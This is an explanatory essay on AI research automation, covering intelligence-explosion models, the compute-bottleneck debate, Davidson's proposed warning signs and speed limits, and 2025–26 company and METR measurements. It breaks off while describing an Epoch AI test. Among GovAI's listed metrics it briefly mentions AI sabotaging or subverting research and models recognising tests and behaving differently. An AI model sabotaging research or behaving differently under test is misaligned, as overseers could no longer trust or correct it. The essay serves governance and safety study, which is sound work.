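# Monitoring and Disclosing the Speed of AI Research Automation

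## How AI could speed up its own development

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, including writing code, reading papers, producing training data, and designing and running experiments. AI companies use their own models this way, and each better model can help build the next one. If this feedback loop grows strong enough, AI could improve faster than regulators or the companies themselves can prepare for the results. Some researchers have therefore proposed that companies measure the pace of progress and disclose it to outsiders. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how much faster automated research could go. The small literature on that question relies on both economics and guesswork.

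The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" would set off an "intelligence explosion". Sceptics have often objected that computers need chips, and that nobody can design and manufacture better chips overnight. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) addressed this objection by assuming that the stock of chips never changes and asking how far AI could get by improving everything else.

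### Computing power and software

Developers make better AI systems by using more computing power or better software. Computing power grows when companies spend more on chips or engineers design better ones. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was essentially a much larger GPT-2, trained with more computing power on more data, and it could write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced rambling text. Software here means everything else: the structure of the model, the training algorithm, the quality of the data, fine-tuning (further training that steers a model towards the behaviour its developers want) and the programs around a model that let it use tools or work in steps.

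Software progress is hard to measure because some of it consists of new abilities. No one has a good unit, for example, for how much better a helpful chatbot is than the raw text predictor it was built from. Researchers can measure gains in efficiency, which means getting the same performance from less computing power. Eth and Davidson estimated that efficiency was doubling about every six months, with substantial uncertainty.

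Eth and Davidson use the term ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation") for AI that can fully automate AI research and development. ASARA might lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, while hardware stays constant. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes this as one of the three types. Hardware is assumed constant for the sake of argument, but in practice companies would keep buying chips, which would add to the speed.

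ASARA would speed up AI research immediately, because training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that a company with enough chips to train a leading model in 2025 could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, and many millions within a few years. Early copies might be inefficient. If a system needed thousands of seconds of "thinking" to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But efficiency would improve, and Eth and Davidson roughly guess that its doubling time might drop from six months to one or two.

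### A toy model

Such a jump could still be followed by a slow decline. To show what determines whether it is, Eth and Davidson imagine a fixed set of chips that can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers, and after another doubling, four. But each doubling takes more papers than the last because the easy discoveries run out.

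| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed (fizzle) | Months taken | Papers needed (explosion) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, a workforce that only doubles falls behind and progress slows. If each requires only 50% more papers, the workforce gets ahead, and every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. These intervals add up to eight months, so the model implies infinitely many doublings in that time. Physical limits would stop any real system from doing this, but nobody knows how far above the first ASARA those limits lie.

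Outside the toy model, a single quantity does the work of the paper counts. The returns to software research, written r, are the number of times AI software doubles in capacity each time cumulative research effort doubles. (An improvement in ability counts as one doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would.) One doubling of software then requires 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, which means multiplying all the work ever done by 2^(1/r). The new work needed for each doubling grows by the same factor. Since the AI workforce has doubled in the meantime, the time needed grows by only half that factor:

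time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, software capacity doubles at a steady rate. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the next four take about 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the one before, so the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even with this slowdown, software capacity grows about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson thought this was roughly comparable to the yearly gain at the frontier in 2025 from chips and software together, and it would come when AI could already do all of AI research.

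### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r before ASARA exists by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. The research group Epoch AI did this for computer vision, measuring effort by the number of publishing authors, and got a median of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. Eth and Davidson raised the computer vision figure to allow for new abilities and for improvements made after the main training run, and got a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then lowered it to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers' computing power grew fast throughout the period of historical progress but would not grow in their scenario.

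That range extends from below the threshold to above it. In a footnote, they put the probability of an explosion at 30 to 60%, assuming that hardware stayed constant after ASARA arrived and that no human decision or social pressure prevented it. They were reluctant to publish the estimate because they feared readers would anchor on it.

In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) defined ASARA more exactly as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Progress would speed up by far less than the resulting 900-fold increase in thinking, because adding researchers in parallel has diminishing returns and experiments still need chips. Drawing on surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model, among other evidence, they estimated that software progress would initially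 be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

Their estimate of r depends heavily on judgement. They started from the computer vision figure of 1.4 and doubled it to 2.8, because a more efficient training method also yields more capable models. They raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after training, then lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would not grow. Fixed hardware also keeps researchers from reaching new scales where they could make easy discoveries, so they lowered it again to 1.7. A final deduction, for returns that worsen as software approaches its limits, left 1.2, and they let r vary between 0.4 and 3.6. A slightly different choice for one of these adjustments could put the estimate below 1.

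Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with values drawn at random from these ranges. AI made more than three years of progress within one year in about 60% of them, and more than ten years in about 20%. A "year of progress" means a recent year's gains from chips and software together. Because Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of those gains, three such years require six years of software progress. A speed-up of 8 that held steady for a year would be enough. The 60% figure therefore depends a good deal on the initial jump, and less than one might think on any acceleration afterwards. At the median values, each doubling starts out only about 3% shorter than the last. Making ten years of progress in one requires r to stay high for a long time and the limits of software to be very far off, and Davidson and Houlden admit that their estimate of those limits involves a fair amount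 of guesswork.

### Objections

Much of AI research consists of running experiments, which require chips. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett accept that an explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but they doubt that it is. The "elasticity of substitution" measures how well one input can replace another. When it is below 1, a shortage of one input limits output, however plentiful the other. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and argue that with a similar elasticity in AI research, an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. They also point out that years of better programming tools had sped up science only marginally. They call the evidence low-quality but conclude that an explosion is unlikely by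 default.

Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first restated the objection with the standard formula for combining two inputs. Let K be computing power, L research labour and Y the pace of software progress:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, Y can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ), even with unlimited labour. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which caps progress at roughly six times today's pace. Davidson finds this cap implausibly low, because an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early. He adds that the factory data come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several powers of ten. He also argues that research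 depends on experiments, which need less compute as software becomes more efficient.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that efficiency does not make more of these possible. Davidson replies that such experiments became scarcer over the preceding decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, but progress did not slow. He guesses that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2, progress is capped at about 32 times today's pace, and the cap would hardly matter in the early stages. He gives a 10 to 40% chance of a very large explosion (at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute in under a year) despite the bottleneck, but grants that a hard limit might well exist. Neither side has a direct measurement of ρ for AI research, so the dispute is over how closely manufacturing resembles it.

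The same side has since made a larger concession. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that many algorithmic advances pay off only when developers also train on a larger scale. If fixed training compute halved the rate of progress, it would halve r, and the note accepts that this "could very plausibly block" an explosion. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, although it already includes some deduction for fixed hardware. Forethought is more confident that data itself won't prevent an explosion. Companies now improve their training data largely by drawing on human experts, which will stop working once AI surpasses them. AI would then have to produce better examples than any that exist, which is harder. That added difficulty would apply at every later stage too, so each step would take longer than it otherwise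 would, but still less time than the step before.

Training time is a more tractable problem. A leading model took about three months to train in 2025, and AI cannot improve every week if each new model takes that long. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If software would otherwise have to double five times before the pace of progress doubled, it now has to double six times, because one more doubling is needed to halve the training time. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer. This estimate assumes that training runs have been shrinking all along. If full automation arrives suddenly, while a run still lasts 100 days, an explosion takes about three times as long in Davidson's spreadsheet model and is unlikely to finish within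 ten months. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulations, no result changed by more than two percentage points. Eth and Davidson left open whether the efficiency gains would be enough both to shorten training and to make AI smarter, since gains used for the first are not available for the second.

The data behind r are the weakest part of the case. Counts of authors or papers in one field miss the ideas it borrows from others, as language modelling did from computer vision. The record of software efficiency is often a single average growth rate, which cannot show whether progress sped up or slowed down. The underlying economic model was built for whole economies that grow by a few per cent a year. Estimates of r also depend heavily on the treatment of computing power. If computing power had two-thirds of the weight among research inputs and stopped growing, a common way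 of combining the inputs would cut r to a third of its value, and most of the range from 1 to 4 would fall below the threshold. Davidson and Houlden reduced r by only a quarter at the corresponding step.

They do not dispute the weakness. They call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", use wide ranges and offer an online version in which readers can enter their own numbers. Experiments would help more than further statistics on old papers. One experiment could randomly assign researchers computing budgets of different sizes and compare what they discover. Another could test whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones, but it would need enough chips for a frontier training run, which few organisations outside the leading companies have.

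### Why outsiders could miss it

Outsiders can roughly estimate how many chips a company has, since chip purchases and data centres are hard to hide, but they cannot see how fast its software is improving. Eth and Davidson observe that most proposals for governing AI nonetheless rely on hardware. These proposals would have governments track the stocks and flows of chips, or require safety tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Such rules would quickly go out of date in a software intelligence explosion. If training efficiency doubled every month, then after a year a developer with no additional chips could use about one four-thousandth of the computing power to match a model that had just reached the threshold.

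Checks at release have a similar gap, because a company can use its best system for research before it sells access to anyone. Eth and Davidson concluded that tracking AI capabilities through an explosion would require continuous monitoring of companies' research progress and tests of the strongest systems in internal use. Both depend on information that only the companies have, so Eth and Davidson wanted companies to measure their software progress and share the results with trusted outsiders.

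## The proposal, September 2023 to March 2025

In September 2023, eighteen months before the report appeared, Davidson presented most of these ideas in a talk at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He was then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He later published a transcript, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (2024). He ended the talk by asking companies to acknowledge that a large speed-up from AI could be dangerous, monitor for two warning signs, prepare safeguards, and commit to pausing if either sign appeared before the safeguards were ready.

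In his slides, *AI accelerating AI progress*, Davidson called this package a "responsible scaling policy" for one particular risk, using a term that was then new. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, defined the term the same month in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Such a policy specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to go further until those protections improve. Davidson thought research automation differed from the other dangers such policies dealt with. A company could forecast it from its own record of progress as well as from tests of each model. Outside oversight also mattered more, because he thought it illegitimate for one company to gain massive amounts of power, even with perfectly safe AI.

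Davidson's research note, *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), came out on 24 March. He warned that it was "rough" and that he was less confident than usual in its conclusions. Forethought published his report with Eth two days later. Its last few pages contain policy ideas that the two call "preliminary", and they credit a draft of the note for some of them in footnotes. The report is broader and vaguer than the note, which Davidson wrote alone. The detailed warning signs, the speed limit and the exception for a company with a reckless rival are in the note.

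### The report's four recommendations

Eth and Davidson first ask for "ongoing measurement of software progress, disclosed to trusted 3rd parties". They note that their own analysis relied on measurements that OpenAI and Epoch AI happened to have made, which left the picture "spotty". Measurements from inside the leading companies might give society some warning of an explosion. Anyone judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate would also need to know whether its research is about to speed up.

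Second, they recommend assessing how far a model could automate AI research, both before training it and again before deploying it. Companies already tested models for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks, and could add a set of research tasks for the model to attempt without help. They could also track how much existing AI tools raise their employees' productivity and extrapolate the trend to stronger models.

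Companies would then adopt a threshold speed-up and commit not to develop systems that would exceed it unless they had taken specific precautions. Eth and Davidson's example is five times the recent pace of software progress, "across the entire field of research". As an early warning, companies would watch for the measured pace coming within some buffer of the threshold. The report does not specify the buffer's size.

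The last of the four recommendations is for good governance more generally, including legal or contractual protection for whistleblowers and a culture that treats safety as more than a formality. It is the least specific, but it supports the others. If a company keeps its measurements private, its employees may be the only people who know that it has crossed its own threshold.

### Who counts as a trusted third party

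Eth and Davidson do not define "trusted 3rd parties", and their policy section does not name governments as recipients of the measurements. They do say that companies could adopt the policies voluntarily or that regulation could impose them. The note likewise proposes that a "responsible 3rd party organization" approve high-stakes decisions, and it says a company's forecasts could "inform regulatory decisions". For example, if a company predicted that a training run of 10^28 calculations would triple its pace of software progress and one of 10^29 would raise it fivefold, regulators could set safety standards for access to that much computing power.

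Davidson was more specific in 2023, when he told an audience at Anthropic that the outside party should be highly regarded around the world and act in the public interest. He said Anthropic could then stop worrying that OpenAI was about to surge ahead, because OpenAI would need approval from "a responsible US government agency" looking for dangerously fast progress. This is the closest he comes to naming a recipient, although the agency in his example approves decisions, and he doesn't say what data it would see.

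A month after the report, Davidson and two other co-authors published a list of "trusted actors" in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*. These are people who should have access to powerful AI systems so that no small group can use them to seize power, and they include regulators, members of the executive and the legislature, officials of trusted foreign governments, and journalists. *AI-Enabled Coups* also recommends that developers share information about their models' capabilities and their use of computing power, and that governments require them to. The list was not written for disclosing the speed of research, though it would be natural to extend the recommendations to cover it.

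Who receives a disclosure affects what it can achieve. An auditor bound to secrecy could check a company's safeguards, but a rival would learn nothing unless the auditor could at least report that the company was keeping its commitments. Eth and Davidson want companies to have "mutual assurance" that none of them is developing superhuman AI too quickly. Ideally, they add, this would not require much trust between the parties and would work even though software progress is hard to see from outside. They do not describe a mechanism that meets both conditions.

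### The danger level and the first warning sign

Davidson sets the danger level at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halved every twelve months in that period, it would now halve every four, an eightfold reduction over a year. He compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with no additional computing power, but starting from a system that is already very capable. He thinks a 3X speed-up would probably require AI that can automate more than three-quarters of the tasks in AI research, and that progress could become much faster soon afterwards.

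The report's example of 5X is higher and also measures something different. A company can check its own progress against its own records, but a figure for the whole field requires data from its competitors. A single company could pass 3X in secret while the field hardly sped up. The baselines also differ, since 2020–23 is a fixed period and the "recent pace" changes over time. If the pace of progress had already doubled since 2020–23, five times the recent pace would be ten times the 2020–23 pace.

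Full automation would probably exceed both figures. Davidson and Houlden spread their range for the initial speed-up evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 85% of the probability above 3X and two-thirds above 5X. A company that waited for full automation before adopting safeguards would therefore probably be too late by either standard.

Davidson wants a warning before the danger level, so his first sign is a 2X speed-up. The sign is met when a company has made three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less, and the acceleration is "plausibly due to AI". Companies would measure their progress every two months. Many already tracked the falling cost of training, but they would also have to measure gains from better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Davidson chose three years' worth of progress to reduce the chance that a lucky run of discoveries would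 trigger a pause.

Davidson expects the cause to be "pretty obvious" to people inside the company. In doubtful cases, staff surveys and randomised trials, which compare work done with and without an AI system, would help and would let outsiders examine the company's judgement. If the company has met the 18-month condition but does not know why, it should pause at least while it finds out and considers whether progress will slow again. He adds that many of the safeguards might still be necessary if AI turned out not to be the cause.

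If AI is "highly likely" to be responsible, one year's worth of progress in six months is also enough. The company can act on this shorter record because it has less reason to suspect luck.

### Why a second warning sign is needed

Both versions average over the past, so they respond late to a sudden change. To illustrate with an example that is not Davidson's, suppose a company has been progressing at 1X and jumps to 3X overnight when it gives its researchers a new model. The company would meet the 18-month condition only after nine months, when the last 18 months would contain 9 months' worth of progress from before the jump and 27 from after it, for a total of 36. It would meet the six-month condition after three months, because 3 + 9 = 12.

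For a jump to a speed of s times the old pace (with s at least 2), the delay in months is 18/(s − 1) for the longer test and 6/(s − 1) for the shorter one. A bigger jump shortens the delay, but the company also gets more done in each month of it:

| Speed after the jump | Delay, 18-month test | Progress during the delay, at the old pace | Delay, 6-month test | Progress during the delay, at the old pace |
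|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2X | 18 months | 36 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 3X | 9 months | 27 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 5X | 4.5 months | 22.5 months | 1.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 8X | 2.6 months | 20.6 months | 0.9 months | 6.9 months |

However large the jump, the company makes more than 18 months' worth of progress before it meets the longer test, and more than six months' worth before it meets the shorter one. Measuring only every two months can add to this, since at 8X the company makes another 16 months' worth during a two-month wait for the next measurement.

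The first warning sign can come too late even when the acceleration is not sudden. If a company's speed rises in a straight line from 1X to 3X over 18 months, it averages 2X over that period, so it meets the longer test only on the day it reaches the danger level. The six-month version would give the company six months' notice, provided it was already confident that AI was the cause. Davidson acknowledges that the first sign works only if acceleration is "somewhat gradual", which he expected in 2023. He called the sudden case "particularly scary".

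His second warning sign is that AI can do so many AI research tasks on its own that it might soon make a 3X speed-up possible. A company can test for this before its researchers start using a new model, instead of waiting for months of faster progress to accumulate. The test only has to be hard enough that it is "very implausible" that a model could fail it and still triple the pace of progress. It does not have to predict the speed-up.

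Davidson suggests a set of ten tasks. A company might argue that a model unable to do five of them will not greatly accelerate research, even if it makes progress 50% faster. The first tasks could be basic, and the company would design harder ones when its models came close to passing. It should give each model the best available tools, since a model capable of a task might fail it with poor ones. At some point the company would designate a "trigger eval" and would have to pause if a model passed it.

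A pass could be a false alarm, because a model may do well on ten well-defined tasks and still be of little use in a real research project. Davidson would have the company pause development, give a small number of employees access to the model, and use a trial and a survey to measure its effect on their work. If the company decided to proceed, it would review the decision every month for six months and prepare a new test that could trigger another pause. The procedure relies on the company to interpret the results, and the company has a commercial interest in finding that the alarm was false.

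### Pausing and speed limits

After either warning sign, the company would pause development unless it already had the required safeguards. The technical ones are security that can withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and alignment, containment and monitoring strong enough to stop a misaligned AI from corrupting the development of its successors. Davidson says that his descriptions are only a sketch, and that these safeguards would have to go well beyond anything in place at the time. A company that took the commitment seriously would therefore have to start work on them long before a warning sign, or expect a long pause.

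He gives equal priority to external oversight. A responsible outside organisation would have to approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve AI capabilities rapidly, and the existence of this arrangement would have to be public. The oversight is meant to improve the decisions and to reassure competitors, who might otherwise take risks because they suspect that the company is racing ahead.

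Davidson also proposes a development speed limit, though he gives it somewhat lower priority. The company would work out how fast it could advance its overall capabilities while its existing safety procedures still worked, and commit to going no faster. Even good procedures take time, because staff have to repeat tests as models improve, outside overseers have to meet and decide, and whistleblowers have to notice that something is wrong and speak up. Unlike the pause, the limit would govern how fast a company proceeds once it has met the other conditions for continuing.

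He never sets a specific limit. In the 2023 talk he said that he had no strong view on what it should be, but that no company was ready to handle progress at 10X. He proposed that each company state the speed it considered safe and open its reasoning to criticism. A company could later raise its limit by adopting a new policy, ideally because its procedures had improved, though the note does not require that improvement.

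### The exception for a less cautious rival

Davidson would let a company exceed its speed limit if keeping to it would make the company fall behind "a demonstrably less cautious competitor". He attaches a similar exception to his proposal that companies use at least twice as much computing power running AI on alignment research as on improving capabilities. He does not attach one to the pause itself or to the security and oversight requirements, so a company could not use competition to justify continuing without safeguards.

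There is a reasonable case for the exception. If a careful company slows down and a reckless one overtakes it, the slowdown may leave the world worse off. Companies may also be more likely to sign and keep a commitment that does not require them to lose to a competitor they consider dangerous.

Nearly every company can believe that its rivals are less cautious, so two competing companies could both invoke the exception, and both would speed up. The word "demonstrably" is meant to prevent this, but the evidence would have to come from inside the rival company, and a reckless company has little reason to provide it. If the standard of proof is strict, a company may be unable to use the exception even when its fears are correct, but if the standard is loose, the limit will lapse whenever competition is close, which is when the limit matters most.

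If the company itself decides whether the exception applies, the exception largely defeats the speed limit in a close race, though the limit would still bind a company with a comfortable lead. The commitment could survive if an independent body with access to both companies' measurements has to agree. Davidson's requirement of third-party approval for rapid advances suggests this second arrangement, but he does not say that the third party must also approve use of the exception.

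Regulation could reduce the problem by imposing the same limit on every company in a country, but it would not bind competitors abroad. In 2023, METR warned that voluntary commitments would probably not be enough to contain the risks from AI, and described scaling policies as a first step that companies could take themselves.

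## Attempts to measure the speed, 2025 and 2026

The thresholds in Davidson's note and in his report with Eth all refer to the pace of software progress. Companies have since published a good deal about research automation, but they mostly report other quantities, such as the share of their code that AI writes, how much each employee produces, or how often AI succeeds at research tasks. Any of these can rise steeply while software progress speeds up only a little.

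A hypothetical example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose coding is half of research work, and AI does 90% of the coding ten times as fast as people do. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 50 hours for everything except coding, 5 hours for the code people still write, and 4.5 hours for the code AI writes. The total is 59.5 hours, so research goes only about 1.7 times as fast. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, research would go only twice as fast. Software progress would speed up even less, because experiments also need chips. Under the formula Davidson used in the dispute over compute bottlenecks, a 1.7-fold increase in research labour with fixed computing power makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

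### Measured and perceived speed

The easiest way to measure a speed-up is to ask researchers how much faster they work. The main reason to distrust their answers is a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, which Joel Becker and three colleagues described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers with years of experience on large open-source projects, who listed 246 real tasks from those projects. For each task, a random draw decided whether the programmer could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

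The trial that found a slowdown used tools from early 2025, on code that the participants already knew unusually well. In February 2026, Becker and colleagues at METR reported on a follow-up in *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design*. Programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it.

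The gap between measured and perceived speed is harder to dismiss as out of date. Participants in the first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. With an error of that size, a team working 1.3 times as fast would believe it was working almost twice as fast. A company could track the trend by repeating the same survey only if the bias stayed constant as the tools changed, and nobody has shown that it does. Davidson had suggested surveys and randomised trials for cases where the cause of an acceleration was in doubt. The follow-up exposed a problem with trials too, because they need participants willing to do some of their work without AI.

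### GovAI's fourteen metrics

A company that cannot rely on its employees' impressions needs other evidence. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI. They recommend using several together because each has different weaknesses. Companies would have to collect most of the metrics, but outsiders could estimate a few or supply the tools.

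| Metric | Who would collect it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skills | Companies and outside evaluators | Long, ambiguous projects and work alongside people |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Companies and outside researchers | Differences in participants' skill, which make trials hard to compare over time |
| Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Companies | Whether AI would attempt sabotage without instructions |
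| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Companies and outside evaluators | Bad behaviour by models that recognise a test |
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | Companies, with partial estimates by outsiders | The cause of a gain, and the best performance attainable |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Companies, with surveys designed by outsiders | Errors in self-reports, and tasks staff no longer count as theirs |
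| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence | Whether the decisions are good |
| How researchers spend their time | Companies, with software from outsiders | Mental effort and the quality of the work |
| Defects in work produced by AI | Companies | Defects that later checks also fail to catch |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence | Attempts that nobody detects |
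| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Companies, with estimates from public sources | Other reasons for hiring or dismissing people |
| Division of computing power among activities | Companies, with outside estimates | Market pressures that also shift computing power |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence | Changes in chip prices and in the size of training runs |
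| Actions AI may take without human approval | Companies | Exceptions, and approval that is only a formality |

Most of these metrics show how much of the work AI has taken over, or how well people can still oversee it. The one that Chan and colleagues describe as tracking AI progress directly is compute efficiency. A company picks a score on a test and works out how much less computing power its models need to reach that score than they did a year earlier. A doubling of efficiency is not a 2X speed-up, which depends on how fast efficiency was growing before:

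speed-up = log(yearly gain in efficiency now) ÷ log(yearly gain in the earlier period)

If efficiency used to double every year, a 2X speed-up means that it now quadruples every year.

Measuring this properly may require a company to train extra models that it has no other use for. The result can also fail to show a method's limits, since the computing power needed to score 50% on a test could fall every year while the best attainable score stays at 75%. In addition, some improvements save more computing power in larger training runs. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network in runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The same invention therefore counts as 2.7 or 4.7 doublings of efficiency, depending on the scale, and a company that only trained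 larger models could appear to have better researchers.

Many of the other metrics lag behind events and may change little at the most important moment. If one task that only people can do is holding up research, automating it could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the share of work that AI does. Chan and colleagues add that companies might understate their automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that independent organisations check the figures.

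### Whether better data would settle the dispute

Even accurate figures might not show whether an intelligence explosion is coming. In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, invited AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts to a workshop on the question. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) reported that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people, and the other expected progress to level off earlier. Each group could explain away evidence that seemed to contradict its view.

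Models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example. Someone who expects slow progress can take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame poor software tools that developers will soon improve. Likewise, a rising share of automated tasks might mean that automation is speeding up further automation, or that AI is automating the tasks that are easiest to specify and check and will stall when it reaches the others. Toner and colleagues also describe an "expanding pie", in which research keeps generating new kinds of work that only people can do. Progress could then be very fast with people still essential to it.

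The participants nevertheless agreed that better indicators would be highly valuable. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking the size of the tasks that companies delegate to AI, the gap between internal and released models, and the computing power needed to reach a fixed result in training. These indicators would help more with Davidson's first warning sign than with the dispute about an explosion, because a company can check for the sign without knowing whether the acceleration will continue.

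### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In June 2026 Anthropic published unusually detailed figures about its own work in *When AI builds itself*. It reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's method of attributing lines has gaps, which the company thinks make the figure too low, partly because the lines not credited to Claude include some that other programs generated automatically.

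The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher expressing a personal view, tried to convert the figure into a speed-up for researchers, but he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A commenter on his analysis pointed out that if half of the work is not coding, and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of that other work, engineers could at most double their code output. An eightfold rise suggests that they now write code they would not have bothered with before, or use code in place of other work. Anthropic's examples of such extra work include more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which an engineer thought would have taken a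 person four years.

To measure productivity itself, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. It asked how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower and cited METR's research on overestimates. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions.

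Anthropic's tests of research skill show faster improvement. In one, Claude must speed up the code that trains a small model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these figures are not the speedup in a real training run. Another test examined 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and Mythos Preview proposed a better next step in 64% of them, as judged by another copy of Claude. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models proposed a better step only about 20% of the time. Anthropic concludes that people still have an advantage in choosing what to work on. It also reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

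In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models. It reflects research as a whole better than a count of code does, but it measures the share of work Claude leads, not the speed of research. If that 26% had previously taken 26% of employees' time and now took none, they would work about 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise its work.

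OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also published in September, counted the hours that AI agents spend working. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Until June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. These hours measure effort, so an agent that spends a day on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. OpenAI also found that each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown considerably. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

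Two months later OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

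These are real tasks from OpenAI's researchers, so they are more informative than an artificial test. But the researchers choose what to delegate, so the success rate will understate the agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder problems as the agents get better, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents fail. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Doubling the success rate also does not double the speed of research, since someone still has to find and repair the failures.

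### A test of invention

The companies' figures mostly concern tasks that a person has chosen and defined. Epoch AI tested whether models could carry out a whole project, from idea to result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarised the findings in October. The models had to invent a method for improving a language model after its main training run. People had recently published such a method, SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access.

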